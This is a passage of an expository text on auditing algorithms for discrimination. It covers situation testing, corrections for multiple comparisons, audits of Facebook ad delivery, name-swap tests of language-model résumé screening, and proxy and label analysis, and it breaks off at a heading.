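The result of 3.75 shows that the neighbourhood does badly, but it doesn't establish that the lender's rule disadvantages Black New Yorkers as a group. By the same arithmetic, at least 150 of the 200 applicants who are not Black also got bad ratings, which is three times the city average. The effect on Black New Yorkers also depends on how many of them live in the neighbourhood. If it accounts for a tenth of the city's Black applicants, the figures establish only that at least 9.4% of the whole group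 got bad ratings. The investigator would need figures from the other neighbourhoods to show a citywide disparity, and would also need a legal argument about whether the lender was using the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

Ruggieri and colleagues tested the inference by hiding the protected traits in the German data. In one context, 95% of the people aged about 30 or under were women who were not single, and 70% of such women were in that age group. From these two figures and the ratings by age, the method inferred a lift of at least 3.19 for the women, and the true lift was 3.37. However, the inference is sensitive to small changes in the figures. With 90% in place of 95%, the guaranteed lift falls to 1.93. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the researchers took their background figures from the same file, and real census tables rarely describe such specific groups.

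### Situation testing on past records

In a live situation test, investigators send out pairs of testers who are alike except for a protected characteristic. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini imitate this in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (2011) by searching the records for similar people. Their method addresses the main weakness of rule mining because it compares each person only with others who have similar qualifications.

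The investigator first needs to measure how much each other applicant differs from a woman the bank refused. The measure should use only features that may lawfully affect the decision. A common measure scores each feature from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. For a numerical feature, the score is the difference between the two people's values divided by that feature's range in the file. For a category, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not.

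Suppose incomes in the file run from £20,000 to £120,000 and time in the current job from 0 to 20 years. A man who earns £10,000 more than the woman and has been in his job four years longer scores 0.1 on income and 0.2 on time in the job. If both rent their homes, the third score is 0 and the distance between the two people is 0.1.

The investigator then picks the *k* nearest women and the *k* nearest men and compares the bank's decisions. If *k* is 15 and the bank refused 12 of the women and 6 of the men, the gap is 80% − 40%, or 40 percentage points. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is:

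*(p₁ − p₂) − 1.645 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / k}*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two refusal rates, and the result is 13 percentage points. The investigator flags the woman if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, then repeats the comparison for every other woman the bank refused. A program then looks for a short description of the women flagged, such as "under 35 and applied at the northern branch". Ruggieri and Turini, in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, recommend simple descriptions, even if they are less accurate, because legal experts have to assess them. They want the law to supply the threshold and mention the four-fifths rule, but that rule fits badly because it applies to the ratio between two rates, and the gap used here is a difference.

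A claimant often needs a comparator in disparate treatment and direct discrimination claims. A woman suing a bank can use the search to find men with similar records whom the bank treated better. But similar records do not prove that her sex was the reason for the difference, and the bank will probably dispute that the men are comparable.

The distance measure is the easiest part to challenge. If the man in the example owned his home while the woman rented hers, the distance between them would rise from 0.1 to 0.43. That one mismatch counts as much as the difference between the lowest and highest incomes in the file. Researchers have tried to make the choice of features and weights less arbitrary. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang et al., 2016) uses a causal model to guide which features count and how much. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning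 Models* (2024) describes a method by Lenders and Calders that learns the weights from data. But if postcode strongly influenced past decisions because it stood in for race, a high learned weight on postcode would make Black and white applicants look too different to compare.

The bank can also point to qualifications missing from the file, such as those shown by a reference or an interview. Records can also hide discrimination when they cover only people who passed an earlier screen. If that screen let through only exceptional women, equal treatment of the remaining men and women may be discriminatory, because the women deserved better outcomes.

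Romei and colleagues applied the method to 3,790 proposals in an Italian competition for research funding. They used it to find contexts of possible discrimination against women, tested these with logistic regression, and discussed four in detail. The regression is useful because it can account for several explanations at once, but it cannot correct for a qualification that nobody recorded. Running it on the same records that suggested the pattern also does little to rule out coincidence.

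### Comparing people with a counterfactual version of themselves

Ordinary situation testing compares a woman with men who have the same income and savings. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) argue that this can be unfair to her, because being a woman may have lowered her income. They still compare her with the women whose records are most similar to hers, but they choose the men whose records are most similar to an estimate of what hers would have been if she were a man.

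The estimate comes from a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on the others. The computer uses the equations to work out what is particular to this woman, changes her sex in the model, and recalculates the features that depend on it.

The researchers tried this on 5,000 invented loan applicants. Their equations reduce women's salaries by $15,000 on average and their account balances by $5,700. The bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. A woman with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $26,000 reaches only $220,000, so the bank refuses her. It would also refuse a man with the same finances, so ordinary situation testing would probably find little or no gap. Adding back the average reductions gives her male counterpart a salary of $105,000 and a balance of $31,700. His total is $263,500, so the bank lends to him.

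Alvarez and Ruggieri also used survey data on 21,790 law school applicants, to which they applied their own admission rule, based on the entry figures of a top school. The table gives the number of people each method flagged with *k* = 15.

| Data and protected trait | People tested | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented loans, sex | 1,712 women | 55 | 288 |
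| Law school, race | About 3,500 non-white applicants | 33 | 256 |
| Law school, sex | About 9,500 women | 77 | 78 |
| Law school, race and sex combined | About 1,830 non-white women | 14 | 130 |

Flagging more people does not make the counterfactual version more accurate. In the loan data, the method found a penalty that the researchers had built in. For the 233 women whom only the counterfactual version flagged, the bank had refused 99% of the men with similar finances, so the bank has an obvious answer to a claim of direct discrimination.

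The method can flag people whose applications succeeded. A simpler check, which counts only cases where the bank would refuse a woman and accept her male counterpart, found 376. Adding the nearest neighbours to that comparison raised the number to 420. The published averages imply that all 44 extra women received their loans and so had no refusal to challenge, although their neighbours' refusals may reveal a pattern close to the cut-off.

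Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the method for indirect discrimination claims under EU law, and it suits such claims better. It can show that a neutral rule passes on a disadvantage that began elsewhere. The deployer can still justify the rule, and the researchers accept that a bank might well justify using income and savings. They describe their results as prima facie evidence only.

The result depends on the causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that the people involved should agree on one, but that seems unlikely once they are suing each other. In the loan example, the average penalty takes $43,500 off a woman's total, so the bank refuses women with totals between $181,500 and $225,000 whose average male counterparts would get loans. If the bank's expert persuaded the court that the penalties were a third as large, that band would be only $14,500 wide, and the records alone may not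 show which expert is right.

Both kinds of situation testing are also sensitive to *k*. In the loan data, raising *k* from 15 to 250 increased the ordinary method's count from 55 to 204, and the counterfactual method's from 288 to 534. Larger groups reduce the influence of chance but include people who are less alike. With a large enough *k*, the test measures only the overall gap between men and women. An investigator should fix *k* before seeing the results and report what happens with other values.

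### People harmed by a combination of traits

Comparing outcomes separately by race and by sex can hide harm to non-white women. Alvarez and Ruggieri compare two ways to test for this harm. The first, for what they call multiple discrimination, tests each applicant's case separately for sex and race discrimination and counts her as harmed only if both tests find a gap. The second, for what they call intersectional discrimination, treats "non-white woman" as a single trait and compares applicants who have it with everyone else.

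In the law school data, the counterfactual method found 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination, including those 8. Alvarez and Ruggieri say EU law recognises only multiple discrimination, so they see this result as support for legal scholars who want the law to recognise intersectional claims.

The averages for the other 122 women suggest a simpler explanation. In the test for sex, the rule rejected 96% of the women's group and 94% of the men's. In the test for race, it rejected 93% of the non-white group and only 23% of the white group, so most of these women could have brought a strong claim based on race alone. The experiment shows that demanding proof on every ground at once is a mistake, but it is much weaker evidence that claims on a single ground would miss these women. The case for an intersectional test is strongest when neither single-trait test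 finds anything.

### False alarms and how to correct for them

The number of possible groups grows very quickly as more traits are recorded. Suppose a file records two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and whether each person is disabled. Each trait can also be left unspecified, so there are 3 × 6 × 5 × 3 − 1 = 269 groups to test, from "women" to "disabled Asian women over 60". If the system treats everyone equally and the investigator tests each group at the 5% level, about 13 groups will seem to be treated worse or better than others by chance.

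Rule mining compares so many groups that some are likely to show large disparities by chance. The most dramatic rule that Ruggieri and colleagues report from the German data has a lift of 9. It concerns 18 people with large savings and one to four years in their current job. Two had a bad rating, and they were the only two people over 52. If age made no difference, the chance that both bad ratings would go to the two oldest people would be 1 in 153. That would be persuasive if somebody had suspected this group in advance, but 10,000 comparisons like this one would produce about 65 such coincidences, and the search generated millions of rules.

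*Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added significance tests to the mined rules. These tests help filter out rules based on only a few people, but an investigator who runs many of them still has to correct for the number of tests.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 269 groups, a result counts only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large by chance, is below 0.05/269, or 0.00019. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% at most, but it makes discrimination against small groups much harder to detect. If a system selects half of a large pool, the selection rate for a group of 25 people would have to be about 20 percentage points lower to be significant in a single test, and about 37 points lower after the correction.

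The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, say to 10%. The investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 0.10/269. The procedure finds the last p-value that is below its limit, and flags that group and every group above it in the list. Suppose the five smallest are:

| Rank | P-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
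|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00019 | 0.00037 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00019 | 0.00074 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.00019 | 0.00112 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.00019 | 0.00149 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00019 | 0.00186 |

If no later p-value meets its limit, Benjamini–Hochberg flags three groups and Bonferroni flags one. An uncorrected search would flag all five, along with every other group with a p-value below 0.05. The 10% guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of related ones, but it may be only approximate for overlapping groups such as "women" and "women over 60".

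Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice for deciding which groups to investigate, because a false lead only creates some extra work. Bonferroni is safer for an expert who must defend a particular finding in court. Situation testing also needs a correction, since it runs a separate test for each person. Alvarez and Ruggieri correct for the number of protected traits in their tests for multiple discrimination, but not for the number of people. Testing 1,712 women at the 5% level could produce about 86 false alarms. In the loan data, the counterfactual method found 272 significant cases, well above that number, while the ordinary method found 44, which is below it.

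The best protection against chance patterns is to test them on data that wasn't used to find them. An investigator can search one part of the file, write down the few patterns that look worst, and test only those on the rest, much as Holstege and colleagues did with the Dutch student records. Later decisions by the same system are even better for this, provided the deployer has not changed it. A claimant who suspected discrimination against her own group before anyone searched the file needs to test only that hypothesis. She should put her suspicion in writing before she sees the data, or the other side may argue that her expert tried hundreds of groups and reported only the worst result.

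## Testing a system from outside

Someone who can't get a deployer's past decisions may still be able to generate new ones by submitting inputs she controls and comparing the results. Collier did this at St George's when he changed the sex and ethnicity on a half-finished application. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, by Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, surveyed attempts to examine automated systems around the world. Many of the most notable attempts needed only investigative reporting and basic observation of a system's purpose, policies, inputs and outputs.

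A tester also has more control than someone comparing nearest neighbours in old records, because she can make two applications identical except for the name.

### Four ways to run a test

In the oldest design, testers send employers matched applications. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Testers assign the names at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain such a gap. But a name can suggest age or social class as well as race.

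Websites that adapt to each visitor may have no application form, so testers create accounts and operate them with a program. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes an experiment in which simulated men saw more Google ads than simulated women for a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertisers, the websites or the users had caused the difference. Fake accounts also lack the long histories of real ones, and most platforms forbid them, so testers face legal risk.

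Real users can instead donate records of what a system showed them or decided about them. Researchers don't assign traits at random in this design, and volunteers may differ from other users. Uneven participation distorts the figures, as it does in surveys that ask applicants about their race. If women who were refused are more likely than everyone else to donate their records, women's refusal rate will look too high.

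In the fourth design, the tester buys advertisements and measures who sees them.

| Design | Inputs | Randomisation | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched applications | Invented applications, alike except for one trait | Which application gets which name | Callback, score or offer | The name may signal more than the trait |
| Test accounts | Profiles that a program operates | Which accounts get the trait | Ads, prices or listings | Fake accounts differ from real users |
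| Donated data | Real users' records | None | Whatever the system showed or decided | Volunteers differ from other users |
| Paid advertisements | Ads that the tester buys | Which people go into each test audience | Who saw each ad | The ads may differ in more than the tester intended |

### Separating the platform's choices from the advertiser's

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. Each time it has a space to fill, Facebook holds an auction based on the advertisers' bids and its own predictions of how likely the user is to respond to each ad. If two bids are equal, the ad that Facebook predicts the user is more likely to click tends to win.

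If mostly men see a job ad, the advertiser may have targeted men, rival advertisers may have outbid it for women, or more men may have been online. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues ruled out these explanations by running ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. They kept the budget constant because it affected who saw an ad. When they ran identical ads, the audience was over 55% male at the lowest budget and under 45% male at the highest, probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women.

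With equal budgets, an ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, while one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. Facebook might have learned from users' clicks who liked each ad. To test this, the researchers made pictures about 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was about 60% male for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interest and about 45% male for the female equivalents. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

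The researchers then advertised real job listings. The ads' audience was up to 90% male for lumber jobs, up to 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and up to 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

Facebook reports viewers' location but not their race. The researchers therefore used public voter files from North Carolina, which record race, to build an audience of Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. For the housing ads, they repeated the test with the areas swapped so that they would not mistake differences in local tastes for racial differences. Some of these ads reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others reached audiences that were only 51% Black.

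### Controlling for qualifications

Facebook could justify showing lumberjack ads mostly to men by arguing that more men are qualified for the job. American employment law allows some differences that reflect a job's requirements, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that rules out this explanation. They paired ads for jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers or in industries with different proportions of women. If a platform considers only qualifications, both ads should reach the same mix of men and women. They ran each pair on three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

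| Job | Ads compared | Women already in such jobs | Significant gaps on Facebook | Significant gaps on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's and Instacart | 2% and over 50% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia and Netflix | 19% (all staff) and 35% (technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Car dealer and jeweller | 18% and 62% (industry figures) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

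The Facebook result is strong. When the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking likely applicants, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three runs for each job still showed a gap, so the advertiser's choice of goal was not the only cause. Facebook could still argue that it was predicting interest, which the design does not control for.

The LinkedIn test rules out a very large skew but not a moderate one. LinkedIn hides the location of viewers in counties with very few viewers, so the researchers could not infer the sex of 31% to 44% of viewers in the runs for which they gave a breakdown. In one delivery-driver run, women made up 54% of the identified viewers for Instacart and 49% for Domino's. This five-point gap is in the expected direction, but with 900 identified views it needed to reach about 6.5 points to be statistically significant.

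The same researchers extended the method to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). They paired for-profit colleges, where 25% of students nationally are Black, with public ones, where 14% are. With neutral pictures, the for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black viewers in all six runs, and the gap was significant in five. With pictures from the colleges' own ads, the gap for one pair grew from 7 to 11 points. But colleges are harder to match than driving jobs because they differ in reputation and in whom they have recruited before.

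### Testing Meta's correction

In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a case with the US Justice Department and agreed to reduce skew in the delivery of housing ads. The settlement compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all recent ad views among the people the advertiser targeted:

*variance = ½ × Σ |target share − actual share|*

If men and women should each get 50% of an ad's views but get 40% and 60%, the variance is 10%. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's correction by running 36 pairs of ads. They labelled one copy in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the correction on.

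Without the correction, the racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. But the researchers could not see Meta's target shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads, which were therefore bound to look close to the target.

Comparing audiences avoids this problem. An ad for a hair product reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without the correction and 43–44% Black when labelled as housing. Meta had voluntarily extended the correction to employment and credit ads, but with those labels the audience was still 55–60% Black. The test used only one ad, shown to three audiences, and the ad was not for a job or a loan. The result is still good reason to doubt that the voluntary version works as well as the housing one.

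The researchers also found that the correction reduced the number of people each ad reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. The settlement counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero.

### Name-swap tests of language models

Some employers now screen résumés with language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Testers can cheaply send these models thousands of matched applications. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real American job postings, mostly entry-level, and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers asked each of 14 models for a yes-or-no decision on whether to advance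 each candidate to a phone screen. For 13 of the models, they also ran 48,048 pairs that compared men with women.

The table shows the results for five models, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour white or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
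| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest in favour of women, at 5.80 points. Neither gap for GPT-5.4-mini was statistically significant. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed between generations of models. They have good evidence that many newer models slightly favour Black and female names in this task, but only one of their models dates from 2023, so their evidence about the earlier generation as a whole is weak.

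### How many pairs a test needs

These results also show how to plan a test. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, and those pairs reveal nothing about the gap. It said yes only to the white name in 953 pairs (*b*) and only to the Black name in 443 (*c*). McNemar's test compares these two numbers:

*χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)*

The result is 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

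To work out the sample size in advance, write *q* for the share of pairs in which the answers differ and *d* for the gap the tester wants to detect. With *N* pairs, the typical chance error in the measured gap is about √(*q*/*N*). For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% level, the gap must be about 2.8 times that error, which gives:

*N ≈ 7.85 × q / d²*

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 6% get different answers | Pairs needed if 15% do | Unpaired applications needed per group |
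|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,700 | 11,800 | 29,000 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 2,900 | 7,200 |
| 3 points | 520 | 1,300 | 3,100 |
| 5 points | 190 | 470 | 1,100 |

The figures in the last column are based on an assumed success rate of 25% for the favoured group. They help explain why Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to test 108 large American employers.

Testing several models requires more pairs for each test, about 80% more with a Bonferroni correction for 14 models. Repeating the same pair adds no information if the model always gives the same answer, so the pairs need a variety of names, jobs and work histories. Pairs for the same job may also get similar answers. Gao and colleagues treated each job posting as a single observation to check whether this affected their conclusions, and it did not.

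### Why the studies disagree

*Bias in the Tails* (2026) cites several studies that found the opposite, including Wilson and Caliskan (2024) and Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in which models often ranked candidates with white-associated names above those with Black-associated names. Chance explains some of the disagreement between studies. If an unbiased model gives different answers in 6% of pairs, a test with 500 pairs can show a gap of two percentage points in either direction.

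The choice of model also matters. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither.

Researchers also differ in what they ask the model. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on one candidate, whereas others ask for a score or a choice between two. Suppose a model picks the first of two candidates 60% of the time, whatever their names. If the white-sounding name always comes first, the test will show a false preference for white candidates. Reversing the order in half the trials removes this error. *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that audits often adopt paired comparisons without checking for such effects.

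*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises two studies which suggest that results can depend heavily on how a test is designed. Vohra and Ravikiran registered their plans in advance and changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones. Tonneau and colleagues found, using 14.8 million prompts, that different cues for the same group could change the size and even the direction of the measured bias. A test with one list of names therefore measures a model's response to those names, and other signs of race may have different effects.

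*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 40 male and 40 female first names from each of five ethnic groups. The model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. Five ethnic groups and two sexes make ten groups and 45 possible pairs, so one striking gap is weak evidence of a general pattern.

Gao and colleagues' study is the best guide to yes-or-no screening for entry-level jobs because it is large and uses a consistent method. It does not establish the direction of bias in a different model, prompt or ranking system.

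### What outside tests cannot show

A name-swap test does not measure outcomes in the real applicant pool. Suppose a program rejects everyone who has had a career break, and 30% of the women who apply have had one, compared with 10% of the men. Swapping names will show no gap, because both versions of each application have the same work history. But the program passes 70% of women and 90% of men, a ratio of 0.78. Name-swap tests are therefore useful for disparate treatment and direct discrimination claims, but finding no gap is a poor defence against claims of disparate impact or indirect discrimination. Removing names may also leave traces of a candidate's background. *Beyond the Name* looked for such traces in 620 résumés, and its tests of nine models found that the writing itself could reveal the background.

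The tester usually doesn't know the deployer's settings either. Nemotron's scores of 78 and 85 would lead to different decisions if an employer interviewed everyone above 80, but to the same decision if the cut-off were 70. An employer may also use its own prompt, or a vendor's product with extra filters. Gao and colleagues note a federal judge's June 2026 ruling that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated, but their own results for general-purpose models are weak evidence about Workday's product. An earlier test may also no longer apply once a vendor updates its model.

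Finally, a test can show that changing one thing changes the result, but not how the system produced the difference. Ali and colleagues established that Facebook's software responded to images. They could not see whether it predicted interest from users' recorded sex or from something else, such as their past clicks. In Europe, the answer could decide whether a claim is for direct or indirect discrimination, and so whether Facebook could try to justify the skew.

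### How far courts and regulators have relied on outside tests

American courts have accepted human testers for decades. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester who was falsely told that no apartments were available could sue, even though she did not intend to rent one. Tests of algorithms have a shorter record, and the clearest success so far came in the Netherlands.

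Between 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness ran real job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands and five other countries. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had failed to rebut a presumption of indirect sex discrimination. It said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025). Global Witness had no access to Meta's code, but its test was enough to require a response from Meta. The institute's rulings are not legally binding, however.

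In October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job ads. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

In the United States, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, has sued Meta under the District of Columbia's civil rights and consumer protection laws over how it delivers college ads. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Discriminatory College Ads* reports that the allegations come from the 2024 study of for-profit and public colleges. In July 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* accepts the delivery algorithm as a specific practice that could cause a disparate impact. It also rejects, for now, Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230, the federal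 law that protects platforms from liability for what others post, because the complaint concerns how Meta itself steers the ads. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court has not yet weighed the study as evidence.

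## Tracing a disparity to its cause: proxies, labels and features

The Facebook experiments showed that the platform's software responded to pictures, but they did not show why it sent some ads mostly to men. An investigator with access to a model or its training data can look for the reason. Finding it can help her identify the practice behind a disparate impact, prove direct discrimination or challenge the deployer's justification.

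### Where a disparity can enter a model

Several parts of a system can contribute to the same gap, so the investigator changes one part at a time and measures the gap again.

| Possible source | Check | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome chosen for prediction | Train the same kind of model to predict another reasonable outcome | The gap changes a lot and accuracy changes little |
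| Biased past decisions | Compare old decisions with how people later performed | One group did better than the decisions implied |
| Unrepresentative data | Compare errors by group, then add records for the smaller group | That group's errors fall |
| Features | Remove or alter one feature | The gap shrinks |
| Threshold | Recalculate selection rates at other thresholds | The gap depends heavily on the threshold |

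The check on past decisions usually covers only the people who were successful. An investigator who looks only at overall accuracy can also miss unrepresentative data. Suppose a developer trains and tests a model on 9,500 men and 500 women, and its predictions are correct for 90% of the men but only 60% of the women. Its overall accuracy is 88.5%, which looks respectable.

A disparity can also come from a feature that the developer left out. The case study *Counterfactual fairness* describes a court case about a food delivery platform that ranked its riders and deducted points when they missed work. The platform ran a simulation to avoid penalising riders who had an accident during working hours or lost work because the platform malfunctioned, but it made no such allowance for some other reasons for absence. The court concluded that this was a deliberate choice and not a technical limitation.

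### The health-care score that predicted costs

American hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score with unusually good access to its inputs, its outputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme.

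The software did not use race, but at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers traced the difference to the label, the outcome the software was trained to predict, which was each patient's medical costs for the coming year. The software predicted these costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. The researchers suggest that Black patients receive less care because poverty makes it harder to reach, and because of distrust and doctors' biases.

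To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
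| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity, because nothing else differed between the models. The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. It replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses from the year the score was meant to predict, and that data would not be available when a real prediction is made, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the label can achieve.

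The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Human review did little to correct the score. Doctors could consider anyone above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

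### Why deleting the protected characteristic does not work

Suppose managers hired 60% of 500 men and 40% of 500 equally qualified women. Their employer trains a model to predict these decisions and leaves out sex. The only input is whether an applicant has ever worked part-time, which is true of 10% of the men and 70% of the women. The managers did not consider part-time work when they made their decisions.

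| | Men hired | Women hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has worked part-time | 30 of 50 | 140 of 350 | 42.5% |
| Has never worked part-time | 270 of 450 | 60 of 150 | 55% |

The model learns to give part-timers a score of 42.5% and everyone else 55%. It reproduces part of the managers' bias because most part-timers are women. Men's scores average 53.75% and women's 46.25%, a gap of 7.5 points, compared with the managers' gap of 20.

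The threshold makes the disparity much larger. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 50%, 90% of the men and 30% of the women will get interviews. The adverse impact ratio falls from 0.67 under the managers to 0.33 under the model, even though the model never received anyone's sex as an input.

Real applications contain many more clues than this one. Amazon's retired recruitment tool penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", according to *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*.

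### Testing a suspected proxy

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how much a feature reveals about the protected characteristic, from proxy use, which is how much the model's output depends on that feature. An investigator should test both. A photograph may reveal a person's skin colour, for instance, without a face-recognition system using that information to anyone's disadvantage.

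An auditor can measure capacity by trying to predict the characteristic from the features. In the hiring example, guessing that every part-timer is a woman and everyone else a man is right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 500 for a coin toss. The predictor should be at least as flexible as the deployed model. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began admitting girls. Neither the school's name nor the year of graduation reveals much about an applicant's sex on its own, but together they can identify people who must be men. Checking each feature's correlation with sex separately would miss this.

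An average measure of association can also hide categories that are nearly perfect proxies. Weerts and colleagues examined the Adult dataset, a public file of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The feature that records each person's relationship to the householder has a statistical association with sex of only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing sex from it is right 77% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing "man". But 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" are men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as "wife" are women. These two categories therefore identify the sex of 45% of the people in the file almost without error. Checking each category separately can reveal such proxies, but an investigator who checks many categories needs to correct for the number of comparisons.

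To measure how much a model uses a feature, an auditor alters the feature and runs the model again. In the hiring example, changing "part-time" to "never part-time" moves 350 women and 50 men from rejection to interview, so the feature accounts for all the rejections. Removing the feature and retraining instead shows what a replacement model would do, and that model may rely on another proxy.

She can also add applicants' sex to a test version of the model. The managers hired 60% of men and 40% of women, whether or not they had worked part-time. Part-time work therefore adds no predictive power once the model includes sex, so all its predictive power came from its correlation with sex. If the managers had hired part-timers at a lower rate than others of the same sex, the feature would have had some predictive power of its own.

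Some scholars think this distinction defines proxy discrimination. According to Weerts and colleagues, Prince and Schwarcz limit the term to features that are predictive because the protected characteristic itself affects the outcome. For example, membership of a support group for Huntington's disease could help an insurer predict illness, but only because a gene causes the disease. By contrast, suppose education improves people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. A hiring program that rewards vocabulary will then disadvantage religious applicants, but its accuracy doesn't come from their religion. Prince and Schwarcz would not call that proxy discrimination, although it might still be indirect discrimination.

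### Following the causal paths

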